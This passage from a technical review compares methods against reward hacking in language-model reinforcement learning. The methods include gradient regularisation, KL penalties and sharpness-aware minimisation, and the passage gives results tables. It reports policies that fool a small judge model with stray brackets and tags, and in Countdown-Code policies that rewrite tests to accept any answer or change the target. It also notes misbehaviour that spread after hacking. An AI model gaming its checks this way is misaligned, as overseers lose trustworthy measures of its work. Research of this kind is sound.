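The 1.5B figures in the main results match the second repetition alone, although the caption mentions all three. Gradient regularisation's lead over the KL penalty was smallest in that repetition, at 1.6 points, compared with 3.2 and 1.7 points in the others. The reported figures therefore do not overstate its advantage, which is modest but consistent.

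The comparison with resets is less clear. Gradient regularisation was 6.0 points ahead in the first repetition, 2.1 ahead in the second and 2.2 behind in the third. Its average lead was 2.0 points with a standard error of 2.4, too uncertain to rank the two methods. The starting models and data mattered more than the choice of penalty, since the KL penalty's win rate rose by 13.4 points between the first and third repetitions.

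Ackermann and colleagues also measured how often each reward model agreed with GPT-4.1 Nano on the supervised model's responses. Gradient regularisation did best with the two less accurate reward models, and resets did best with the most accurate one. They conclude that gradient regularisation is more robust to a poor reward model, and that there is less hacking to prevent with a good one. The theory predicts this pattern, but the comparison covers only three reward models. Each repetition also changed the supervised model, so the third set of policies may have started from a better one.

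A cleaner test would keep the supervised model fixed and vary the amount of preference data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares three authors with the gradient regularisation paper, ran a similar test of another method. The method gives less weight to responses whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model. On the Reddit summarisation task with Pythia 1B, it raised the win rate from 21% to 60% when the reward model was trained on about 116,000 preference pairs. With five times as many pairs, it raised the win rate only from 63% to 68% at the best setting. A similar experiment could show whether gradient regularisation also helps most when the reward model is weak.

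As further evidence that the penalty can make up for a weak reward model, Ackermann and colleagues cite the summarisation run in which a strong penalty pushed the Bradley–Terry loss below its starting value. But a low loss does not guarantee good responses, because a strong enough penalty can keep the policy where the reward model's scores are reliable but the responses are mediocre. When they made the penalty on Pythia 1B ten times as strong, the win rate fell by about 11 points.

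Training with gradient regularisation took about half as long on average as training with the KL penalty. Each update takes more computation with gradient regularisation, so its runs must have stopped after fewer steps, probably partly because of its higher learning rate. A run can stop early because it learns quickly or because its win rate soon stops rising, so a shorter training time does not necessarily mean faster learning.

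### Learning rates and tuning

The learning rate was $5\times10^{-6}$ for gradient regularisation and $3\times10^{-6}$ for the other methods, a difference that could by itself explain a lead of a point or two. To address this, Ackermann and colleagues tried $1$, $3$ and $5\times10^{-6}$ at 1.5B and used the best rate for each method. They also report a learning-rate sweep for the KL penalty at $\beta=0.1$ and gradient regularisation at $\gamma=0.03$.

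Choosing a learning rate for each method makes the comparison fairer than using one rate for all of them. But the sweep held $\beta$ fixed, and the best $\beta$ may depend on the learning rate. The best rate for gradient regularisation was also the highest of the three tested, so an even higher rate might have worked better. The rates chosen at 1.5B were also used for the other two model sizes, where the best rates may differ.

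The search over penalty strengths was uneven:

| Penalty | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, $\beta$ | 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.1, 0.15 | 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.1, 0.15 | 0.05, 0.1 |
| Reference Resets, $\beta$ | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |
| Gradient regularisation, $\gamma$ | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.003 |

Trying more settings of a method raises the chance of finding a good one, but also of getting a lucky result. On the listed values, this imbalance works against gradient regularisation. Its largest lead, at 3B, came from a single value of $\gamma$, while the KL penalty was tried at two settings and resets at three. At 1.5B, however, the list omits 0.03, which Ackermann and colleagues give as the best $\gamma$ from their main search, so gradient regularisation had more attempts there than the table shows.

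### The judge and the length of the answers

GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the training pairs and judged the final responses. This is reasonable for a controlled test, which needs one consistent standard to compare with the reward model's imperfect copy of it. However, the results concern GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences rather than people's. If GPT-4.1 Nano is biased towards a certain style, a policy that learns that style from the reward model will appear to improve.

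*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used three different models to judge the same summarisation policies. The policy trained with ordinary GRPO and a KL penalty won 21.0% of comparisons according to Skywork-Reward, 28.6% according to GPT-4.1 Nano and 13.3% according to Gemma 3 27B. The policy trained with the new method won 60.0%, 78.5% and 43.7%, respectively. It did better under all three judges, but its lead was at least 30 points each time. A lead of two points could more easily disappear under another judge.

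These runs also limited responses to 106 tokens, or roughly 80 words, so a policy could exploit a reward model's length bias only slightly. The policies had at most 3 billion parameters, and each reward model was the same size as its policy. Longer responses or larger models would make the test harder.

### What early stopping can hide

Stopping each run according to its win rate requires access to the true reward during training, which trainers normally lack. Stopping this way is also a strong defence against reward hacking in itself, because it ends the run before a hack can do much damage. The AlpacaFarm results therefore show how good each policy was at a favourable moment, but not how long it would have stayed good. A policy might also have a higher win rate because it learned the task more efficiently, rather than because it hacked less.

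A policy's win rate can fall far below its peak by the end of training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, GRPO with a KL penalty reached a win rate of 55.8% on the summarisation task but had fallen to 21.0% by the end of its 2,000 steps. On AlpacaFarm, the same method left Qwen 2.5 3B at 42.3%, below the supervised model's 47.9%, and left the 1.5B model 11 points below its starting point. One of the 1.5B policies answered the Colorado question with five places instead of seven and added four sentences of padding, including a final one stating that all the places were in Colorado.

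That study did not test gradient regularisation, so it does not show whether the method would have prevented the decline. A direct test would be to run the original AlpacaFarm experiment to its full length and report the proxy reward and win rate throughout.

### Tests by other groups

Two tests from outside the original team used other kinds of proxy. The blog post *Using Gradient Regularization to Train Qwen-4B* (2026) describes the smaller one, a hobby project that trained a model on science questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite grading the answers. At first the grader could give only 0, 0.5 or 1, and in 90% of groups every response got the same reward, which left almost nothing to learn from. A finer scale with separate marks for accuracy, conciseness and formatting solved that problem.

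The author then tested the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The model trained with gradient regularisation averaged 65.3%, the one trained with plain GRPO 64.1% and the original model 64.3%. The gap between the two training methods is about two questions, which is smaller than the variation between repeated tests of the same model. The reward curves were also nearly identical, with no sign of a collapse in either run. An earlier post, *Dr. GRPO with Gradient Regularization*, also planned a comparison with Reference Resets, but the published results do not include one.

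Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a much more demanding test in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt that let the model earn reward without solving the problem. They then measured the true reward with the loophole removed.

| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
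|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

Gradient regularisation delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Early stopping would have hidden both the delay and the eventual hacking. At their peaks, the policies trained with and without gradient regularisation performed almost equally well. After one pass through the data, the regularised policy performed twice as well as the other, but after two passes both were useless.

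Deng and colleagues developed the method in the last row. They first train the model briefly on clean examples and find the main directions in which its weights change (five in the version shown). During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies along those directions. They argue that gradient regularisation controls the size of the updates but not whether they point towards the intended task. To support this, they compared the main direction of weight change at steps 20 and 80. On a scale where 1 means no change in direction, the similarity was around 0.8 in a clean run and about 0.2 lower in a run with reward hacking.

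Their method has an advantage over gradient regularisation because the clean examples provide information about the true reward. The comparison may also have put gradient regularisation at a disadvantage, because every method used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, twice the rate that Ackermann and colleagues found best for gradient regularisation. Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

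Still, the collapse is expected when a loophole works reliably, because the penalty almost vanishes once nearly every response exploits the loophole. A learned reward model gives graded scores and may behave differently, but neither test used one.

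## Controlled tests with rule-based verifiers and language-model judges

Reward hacking is easier to measure in mathematics than in open-ended instructions because every problem has a known answer, so researchers can train a policy on an imperfect reward and still count how many problems it solves. Ackermann and colleagues did this with the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In some runs, the proxy reward came from a rule-based verifier that compared the policy's final answer with the known one, and in others it came from a small language model that judged the policy's work.

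The table gives the share of test problems that each policy solved. The figures for the trained 0.5B policies are averages of three runs with their standard deviations, while the 1.5B figures come from single runs.

| Training | 0.5B, verifier | 1.5B, verifier | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 72.9% | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 1.9% |
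| KL penalty | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 72.4% | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 ± 1.0% | 75.7% | 41.0 ± 2.8% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation did best in every column, beating the next best method by 3 or 4 points with the verifier and by 12 to 17 points with the judge. These scores come from the end of training, so they include any late collapse, whereas the AlpacaFarm results come from each run's best point.

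### Three points for layout, two for the answer

The policy was prompted to put its reasoning and its answer inside separate pairs of tags. In the verifier runs, a response could earn up to 5 points, most of them for following this layout.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 2 |
| The layout matches exactly, including spaces and line breaks | 1 |
| The layout matches if spaces and line breaks are ignored | 1 |
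| The tags match | 0.5 |
| The answer is a whole number | 0.5 |

A wrong whole number in a perfect layout therefore earned 3 points out of 5.

Much of the improvement over the untrained models probably comes from learning the layout. Before training, the 1.5B model solved 37.5% of GSM8K but 46.3% of MATH, whose competition problems are much harder. The MATH prompt asked for the answer in a LaTeX box, a common convention in mathematical writing. The low GSM8K score is therefore more likely due to the unfamiliar tags than to weak arithmetic.

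Ackermann and colleagues report that the policy trained without a penalty focused too much on the formatting reward. The policy trained with gradient regularisation followed the layout slightly less well but solved more problems. They regard the focus on formatting as a kind of reward hacking, even though neither reward is hackable on its own.

Points for layout can reinforce wrong answers. Suppose the policy writes four responses to one problem. One is correct and well formatted, one is wrong but well formatted, and two are wrong and badly formatted, so the rewards are 5, 3, 0 and 0. The average is 2, so the well-formatted wrong answer has an advantage of $+1$ and training makes it more likely. Once all four responses follow the layout, the rewards are 5, 3, 3 and 3, with an average of 3.5. The same wrong answer then has an advantage of $-0.5$, and training makes it less likely.

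The layout points thus favour wrong answers only while the policy is still learning the layout. They could still do lasting damage if, early in training, the policy settled on a rigid response style that left little room for reasoning, but the accuracy figures are not enough to confirm this.

Whether this counts as hacking depends on the total reward. At 0.5B, the policy trained with gradient regularisation solved 4.1 percentage points more problems than the unpenalised one, which added about 0.08 reward points per response. If its worse formatting lost it more than that, the unpenalised policy earned a higher total reward while solving fewer problems, which would be hacking. If it lost less, the regularised policy had the higher total reward, and the unpenalised policy was worse at the task it was trained on. The formatting is described as "slightly" worse, which doesn't settle how much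 reward was lost.

If the formatting reward is too large, trainers can also fix the problem by reducing it relative to the other rewards. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained models on programming problems with 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for the format of the reasoning, so that the test results would dominate. A GSM8K run with similar weights would show how much of gradient regularisation's advantage comes from an unusually large formatting reward.

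At 0.5B, the lead over unpenalised training is about seven times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At 1.5B, the lead is 2.8 points, based on one run of each method. Its standard error is about 1.7 points if the two scores on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems are treated as independent, not counting variation between training runs.

The comparison with the KL penalty is less informative. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune $\beta$ for these experiments but used 0.05, a value from their work with learned reward models. Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the penalty and gives 52.1% at 0.5B, so a well-tuned KL penalty should do at least about that well. About 8 points of the 12-point gap between gradient regularisation and the KL penalty therefore reflect a poor choice of $\beta$, though gradient regularisation was not tuned either.

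### Easy and hard problems in MATH

On MATH, Ackermann and colleagues trained only the 1.5B model. It solved 57.6% of the test problems when trained with gradient regularisation and 54.8% when trained without any penalty. The researchers then grouped the problems by subject and difficulty label and sorted the groups into five bands by the untrained model's accuracy.

| Accuracy before training | No penalty, step 250 | No penalty, step 1,000 | Gradient regularisation, step 250 | Gradient regularisation, step 1,000 |
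|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 15.2% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| 20–40% | 39.0% | 37.6% | 39.8% | 41.8% |
| 40–60% | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.9% | 58.7% |
| 60–80% | 76.2% | 73.9% | 75.7% | 76.5% |
| Over 80% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 89.2% |

At step 250, the two policies scored within a point of each other in every difficulty band. After that, the regularised policy improved in all five bands, while the unpenalised policy improved only in the easiest. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can hack even a rule-based reward by concentrating on easy questions.

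The table only partly fits that description. Accuracy fell most in the second-easiest band, by 2.3 points, compared with 0.9 points in the hardest. Relative to accuracy at step 250, the hardest band lost the most, about 6% compared with 3% in the second-easiest. But a policy concentrating on easy questions should not have got worse at questions it already answered correctly three times out of four.

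The figures also imply that the unpenalised policy's overall accuracy on the test problems fell after step 250. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points in the easiest band and fell by at least 0.9 in every other band, so overall accuracy could have risen only if the easiest band contained more than half the problems. It contained fewer than half, as the untrained model's results show. That model solved 83.0% of the problems in the easiest band and at least 11.7% in each of the others, so its overall accuracy would have been at least 47.4% if half the problems had been in the easiest band, but it was 46.3%. The policy therefore did not gain correctness points by giving up hard problems for easy ones, at least on the test set.

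GRPO gives the most weight to problems of middling difficulty, so it does not favour the easiest problems either. For a problem that the policy solves with probability $p$, Bay and Yearick's formula gives an expected weight in the update of $\tfrac78\,p(1-p)$ when the policy writes eight responses. This is 0.11 at $p=0.15$, 0.22 at $p=0.5$ and 0.09 at $p=0.88$. Yet accuracy fell by 1.5 points in the 40–60% band, where the weight is highest.

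Overfitting is a simpler explanation. The policy may have kept improving on the training problems while getting worse at new ones. Gradient regularisation was originally meant to reduce this gap in image classification, so it could help here without preventing any reward hacking.

The formatting reward is another possible cause. On MATH it was worth up to 1 point, compared with 2 for a correct answer. A response earned a third of a point for each of up to three signs of orderly reasoning, such as numbered steps, bullet points or words like "First" and "Finally". A policy can add these signs without reasoning any better, so this reward is easier to exploit than the one for tags.

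Recording correctness and formatting separately on the training problems would help to distinguish between these explanations. Overfitting would raise correctness on the training problems but not on the test problems. If the policy was exploiting the formatting reward, formatting would improve while correctness fell on both sets. If both rewards fell on the training problems, training had probably become unstable. Without these records, "uneven learning" describes the MATH result better than "hacking" does. The result also comes from a single run of each method, and no run used a KL penalty.

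### A small model as the judge

The judge runs provide much clearer evidence of reward hacking. Ackermann and colleagues replaced the check on the final answer with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the same model they used as the larger policy. The judge received the problem, the correct answer, and the policy's reasoning and answer. It was instructed to write a one-sentence judgement, then score correctness and coherence from 1 to 5. Training used only the correctness score, rescaled to between 0 and 2 points, plus the same formatting rewards as before.

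Without a penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply, but the share of problems the policy solved correctly peaked early and then fell. The 1.5B policy ended at 1.9%, down from 37.5% before training. The 0.5B policy ended at 20.7%, above its starting point but less than half of what it achieved with the verifier.

The extra brackets and HTML tags in the hacked responses may have confused the judge about which text was which, because its prompt used similar tags to separate the problem, the policy's response and the correct solution. This guess fits a later experiment in which Ackermann and colleagues used a newer model, Qwen3 4B, as the judge and had it reply with plain labels instead of tags because it performed better that way.

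Gradient regularisation prevented the collapse at both model sizes. At 0.5B, it beat the KL penalty by 16.8 points, about nine times the standard error of the difference. The KL penalty was only 3.5 points ahead of no penalty, which could be chance. At 1.5B, each method was run only once, but the 66-point gap between gradient regularisation and no penalty is too large to dismiss.

The size of gradient regularisation's advantage over a KL penalty remains uncertain, because $\beta$ was again fixed at 0.05. A weaker KL penalty would have done better with the verifier, but a stronger one might have done better with the judge. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, which also used an exploitable reward, the best $\beta$ for the 1.5B model was 0.1. Too strong a penalty would keep the 0.5B policy close to a model that solves 3% of the problems, so the best penalty is probably of intermediate strength. Ackermann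 and colleagues would need to try several values of $\beta$ in the judge runs to find it.

Gradient regularisation did not make up for all of the judge's errors. The regularised 0.5B policy trained with the judge solved 41.0% of the problems, 15 percentage points fewer than the one trained with the verifier. At 1.5B the gap was 8 points. Both judge-trained policies did worse than unpenalised policies of the same size trained with the verifier, so using a reliable automatic check, where one exists, matters more than the choice of penalty.

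The remaining gap may exist because the policy still exploited the judge, though less than before, or because the judge made scattered errors that slowed learning without favouring any particular trick. The *hacked share*, the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong, could help distinguish these causes. It would rise during training if the policy were exploiting the judge, but should fall as the policy solved more problems if the errors were scattered. Because this judge scores responses from 1 to 5, measuring the hacked share would require choosing a minimum score that counts as acceptance.

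### A better judge or a penalty

Trainers can also reduce hacking by using a stronger judge. Ackermann and colleagues trained the 0.5B policy on GSM8K with two larger judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Gradient regularisation with the 1.5B judge matched the performance of unpenalised training with the 4B judge. The regularised run took 84 minutes on eight GH200 processors, and the unpenalised run took 88.

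The time saved at this scale is small, at four minutes or less than 5%. The result would matter more if the next better judge were much more expensive to run, or if no better judge existed. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the 4B judge is from a newer generation of models and used a different reply format.

### Hacks in logic puzzles and code

Several studies have documented hacks other than the brackets and tags that fooled the judge. In these studies, the policy satisfies a rule-based verifier on reasoning and programming tasks without doing the intended work.

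In the train puzzles of Helff and colleagues, for example, models listed the eastbound trains instead of finding the rule that identifies them. In the training experiment, the policy's scores under the original verifier and a stricter one rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, and after 500 steps they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale.

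Across all the models tested, 458 of these shortcuts appeared in the harder ten of 20 difficulty levels and 40 in the easier ten. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, used the shortcut on 368 of 1,000 puzzles, while the full GPT-5 used it on 4. Models seem to have used it when they could not find the rule. A drop in accuracy on hard problems, as on MATH, is therefore a poor sign of this kind of hacking, because the verifier may count hacks on those problems as successes.

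*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a programming task in which hacking can be measured exactly. The task is based on the game Countdown, where players combine a set of numbers to reach a target. The policy receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. The proxy reward depends on whether the test passes, and the true reward on whether the expression solves the original problem.

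When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on this task, two learned to cheat. They also fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before starting reinforcement learning. All of these solutions passed the test, but about 1.2% did so by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it could not find an answer. This changed the outcome for several models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated when trained directly, now cheated on 96.3% of problems.

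The policies cheated in different ways. The 7B model nearly always rewrote the test to accept any answer. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without the fine-tuning, changed the problem instead. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, it found an expression equal to 175 and changed the target to 175.

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on the 7B model, but not gradient regularisation. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept hacking near zero and gave the highest true reward, about 0.78 out of 1. Penalising detected tampering also worked well. Telling the model not to edit the test reduced hacking but hurt its performance on the real task, and the stricter wording reduced the true reward to zero. On the same task, *Right in the Right Way* (2026) added a learned reward based on demonstrations. This nearly matched training on the true reward,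 with very little hacking, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained hacks.

Golechha and colleagues built three loopholes into the tests for more realistic programming problems. They described the loopholes to four open models and told the models not to use them. All four still learned to exploit the loopholes for most of the KL strengths tested (0, 0.005 and 0.02). In other runs, the models learned about the loopholes from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents instead of the prompt. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

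In this project, Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues. In that experiment, models that learned to hack the company's production training environments also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. In the reproduction, the hacking appeared consistently, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some runs.

### Are these hacks sharp?

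The theory behind gradient regularisation applies best to fragile hacks, where a slightly different response would lose the reward. The judge hack could be fragile, since it relied on peculiar formatting. In Countdown-Code, however, the honest solution is the fragile one, because changing a single number or sign in a correct expression will usually make the test fail. Once the policy has rewritten the test to accept everything, any expression passes, even an empty one. Among neighbouring *responses*, the reward is therefore much flatter around this hack than around the honest solution.

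The reward could still change sharply between neighbouring *parameter* settings, but none of the studies of puzzles and code measured this. The closest evidence comes from varying how randomly the models in Countdown-Code chose tokens. The 7B model cheated on 96.3% of problems when it always chose the likeliest token and on 85.0% when it sampled randomly. For the 3B model, the figures were 60.7% and 60.0%. This suggests that such hacks can be robust, but changing how a model samples does not test the effect of changing its parameters.

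None of these studies tested gradient regularisation either. Moya and colleagues tested it only on small simulated problems and used a different correction for their language model. In the closest test, by Deng and colleagues, the penalty delayed hacking but did not prevent it.

Countdown-Code would be a good setting for a further test because its true reward is exact and the experiments take little compute. Each one in the original study took at most 60 hours on two A40 GPUs. The penalty would have to apply from the start of reinforcement learning, before reward hacking became universal. If it prevented the 7B model from hacking the reward, flatness between responses would be a poor predictor of where the method works. If the model still hacked the reward on most problems, the method's success against the language-model judge would appear to be limited to hacks that depend on odd formatting.

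## Flatness-seeking training used for other purposes

Most research on training models towards flat optima has aims other than preventing reward hacking, such as keeping a policy's answers varied or raising its accuracy on new problems. These studies are relevant to hacking only if the reward had errors to exploit and the researchers also measured quality without using that reward. One study of image generation and one experiment on short answers meet both conditions.

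### Varied answers from Flat-RLVR

RLVR usually makes a model better at solving a problem on the first attempt but narrows the range of solutions it tries. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the model before RLVR sometimes solves more problems than the trained one. In *Flat-RLVR* (October 2026), Kim, Lee and Yoon use SAM to limit this narrowing. Lee and Yoon had earlier found that SAM makes simulated robots more robust to noise.

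They add SAM to GRPO, to DAPO and to CISPO, a variant that caps the importance weights but keeps every token in the gradient. Writing $\mathcal L=-J$ for the loss, a SAM update has two steps:

$$\phi'=\phi+\rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal L(\phi)}{\|\nabla\mathcal L(\phi)\|},\qquad \phi_{\text{new}}=\phi-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L(\phi').$$

Here $\rho$ is the length of the shift. To save time, the program takes a SAM step only once every few updates, with ordinary updates in between. Kim, Lee and Yoon also vary $\rho$ with the difficulty of the prompt and the stage of training, and subtract the mean from each gradient in a SAM step. Their main comparisons therefore test all these techniques together rather than SAM alone.

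A Taylor expansion splits the update into the ordinary one and a correction. Let $s_i=\nabla\log\pi_\phi(y_i\mid x)$ be the direction that makes response $y_i$ more likely, $A_i$ its advantage and $G$ the number of responses in the group. With

$$g=\frac1G\sum_i A_i s_i,\qquad M=\frac1G\sum_i A_i s_i s_i^{\top},$$

the SAM update is

$$\phi_{\text{new}}=\phi+\eta\Big(g-\rho\,\frac{Mg}{\|g\|}\Big)+R.$$

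Here $g$ is the usual policy gradient, and $R$ contains the second derivatives of the log-probabilities and all higher-order terms.

The effect of the correction is easiest to see when the directions $s_i$ for different responses are perpendicular. If an ordinary update would change a response's log-probability by $\eta x$, the SAM update changes it by $\eta(x-\rho x^2/\|g\|)$, ignoring $R$. The correction grows with the square of $x$, so it mainly slows the responses whose probability is rising fastest. If $\rho/\|g\|=1$, two accepted responses with $x=0.4$ and $x=0.1$ rise at rates of 0.24 and 0.09, so the gap between them widens half as fast. A rejected response with $x=-0.2$ falls slightly faster, at $-0.24$.

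The general theorem in *Flat-RLVR* compares two correct responses, one likely and one unlikely. The gap between their log-probabilities grows no more with SAM than under GRPO, provided that the correction outweighs the remainder over the whole of training. This condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the measurements are stronger evidence. On a fixed set of prompts, the gap grew more slowly with SAM, and the policy kept more probability on rare correct answers.

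This result does not apply to gradient regularisation as Ackermann and colleagues implement it. The matrix $M$ reflects how a change in the parameters affects which responses the policy generates, and their program omits this effect when it reuses old responses without importance weights. Their penalty acts through the second derivatives in $R$, which Kim, Lee and Yoon treat as negligible.

The experiments used small models trained on MATH, with three runs per setting. Pass@1 is the share of problems a policy solves in one attempt, and Pass@256 is the share it solves at least once in 256 attempts. The mathematics figures are averages over five benchmarks. MBPP is a set of basic programming problems.

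| Model and method | Pass@1 | Pass@1 with SAM | Pass@256 | Pass@256 with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO | 15.6% | 15.2% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO | 16.3% | 16.3% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, CISPO | 15.7% | 15.6% | 65.5% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 6.5% | 6.5% | 48.4% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, DAPO | 6.7% | 6.4% | 47.9% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CISPO | 6.7% | 6.6% | 47.4% | 48.7% |
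| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 18.5% | 18.2% | 59.4% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, GRPO (MBPP) | 56.7% | 54.5% | 85.6% | 89.6% |

Flat-GRPO had a higher Pass@256 than GRPO in every comparison. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in all seven mathematics comparisons, but a gain in all seven is unlikely to be chance. Pass@1 never rose. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 500 problems from MATH, it was 34.0% for Flat-GRPO and 34.6% for GRPO. Ackermann and colleagues had found a gain of nearly three points on MATH with a different 1.5B model and a penalty at every update. Taking SAM steps every five updates instead of every ten raised accuracy over many attempts further but lowered Pass@1.

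SAM found a flatter optimum. Random noise in the parameters raised the loss by 0.44 after GRPO but only 0.06 after Flat-GRPO. However, greater variety does not require flatness. F-GRPO, which gives easy prompts less weight, reached a Pass@256 of 50.3% on Llama, almost the same as Flat-GRPO, though it was two points behind on Qwen.

### When the accepted answers include hacks

None of these experiments measured reward hacking, and the theory assumes that every accepted answer is correct. The update depends only on which answers the verifier accepts. If the verifier is faulty, the accepted answers include hacks, and spreading probability more evenly among them could help or harm.

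In the numerical example, suppose one response is a hack and the other is an honest solution. SAM halves the rate at which the response with $x=0.4$ pulls ahead of the one with $x=0.1$, whichever of the two is the hack. A hack that starts out rare may therefore survive longer early in training, while one that is already spreading fast may take over more slowly. *Flat-RLVR* includes a remark that the method still suppresses incorrect answers, but the remark covers only answers with a negative advantage, and a hack that passes the verifier normally has a positive advantage.

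This matters in practice because Kim, Lee and Yoon want policies that can generate many varied candidates for a verifier to choose from. If a policy hacks in 1% of its responses, a sample of 256 will contain at least one hack 92% of the time, and a verifier with the flaw that the hack exploits will accept it.

### Smaller gradients through token weights

Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, aim for better accuracy on new problems. They start from a theorem that limits a policy's expected loss on new data by its worst training loss within a distance $\rho$ in parameter space, plus a term for the size of the model. To first order, the worst training loss is

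$$\mathcal L(\phi)+\rho\,\|\nabla\mathcal L(\phi)\|,$$

so a smaller gradient norm should improve the guarantee. In practice, the guarantee is empty for language models. With 3 billion parameters and 100,000 training prompts, the term for model size is hundreds of times the largest loss that the theorem allows.

Their method, GRPO-SG, multiplies each token's contribution to the update by a weight that increases with the token's *logit*, the score the model gave that token before converting scores to probabilities. Unlikely tokens produce the largest gradients, so giving them less weight evens out the contributions. The method does not compute a second gradient.

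On logic puzzles, GRPO-SG raised average accuracy from 42% to 63% for a 3B model and from 75% to 91% for a 7B model. On an information-search task, it raised a 3B model's score from 13.8% to 27.3%. In mathematics, it improved results by 2.4 points with one training set and 1.1 with another. The gradient norm also fluctuated less and had fewer spikes.

A smaller gradient norm here does not mean that the policy has reached a flatter region. If a program halved every weight, the norm would halve (ignoring clipping), but the reward at each parameter setting would stay the same. Gradient regularisation changes the direction of the update according to how the gradient varies nearby.

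GRPO-SG may even reduce the variety that Flat-RLVR preserves, because a rare correct answer usually contains unlikely tokens, which GRPO-SG gives less weight. For the same reason, it could slow the spread of a rare hack, but it would give the hack's tokens a high weight once they became likely. Le and colleagues tested neither possibility, and their results are evidence of better accuracy, not of less hacking.

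*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) modifies GRPO to help a model keep its abilities through later fine-tuning. It defines flatness as the reward staying high for all policies within a certain KL divergence, rather than within a certain distance in parameter space. KL divergence depends only on the policy's outputs, so rescaling the network's layers does not change this kind of flatness, which avoids the objection that Dinh and colleagues raised.

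### Sharpness-aware preference training

SAM can also improve DPO, which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a reference model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) addresses *squeezing*, a side effect in which the preferred response also becomes less likely.

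For example, suppose a model gives the preferred token a probability of 15%, the rejected token 5% and a third token 80%. A gradient step of size 1 on the logits, intended only to make the rejected token less likely, lowers its probability to 1%. But the third token's logit rises the most, so that token's probability grows to 90% and the preferred token's drops to 9%.

Luo and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which only the output layer learns. They follow the error, meaning the predicted probabilities minus the target, along each direction in which the loss curves. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, an ordinary step against a rejected response multiplies the error by $1+c\lambda$, where $c$ depends on the learning rate. With the right sign for the shift, SAM changes the factor to

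$$1+c\,(\lambda-r\lambda^2),$$

where $r$ grows with SAM's step length. The error therefore grows more slowly, especially where the curvature is high, and squeezing is weaker.

Their practical method, logits-SAM, shifts only the output layer, which holds 4.6% of the parameters in Pythia 2.8B and 1.8% in Mistral 7B. It adds 2–3% to training time. Ackermann and colleagues shift only the transformer blocks, so the two methods measure sharpness in different parts of the network.

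With Pythia 2.8B, logits-SAM raised DPO's win rate against the supervised model from 70.5% to 72.3% on dialogue and from 84.2% to 89.6% on summaries, as judged by GPT-5 mini. In a safety test on Gemma 2B, the untrained model refused 72.3% of harmful requests. DPO alone lowered this to 70.8%, while DPO with logits-SAM raised it to 75.4%. The measured change in flatness was modest, with the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues falling by 11% in Mistral 7B.

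Squeezing resembles reward hacking in that the training loss can improve while the model moves away from good answers, but it is caused by how training redistributes probability rather than by the preferences themselves. Ackermann and colleagues suggested that Reference Resets did little for DPO because DPO has no reward model whose peaks could mislead the policy. Logits-SAM still helped DPO, so a higher win rate after sharpness-aware training is, on its own, weak evidence that the training prevented hacking.

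### A smoothed reward for image models

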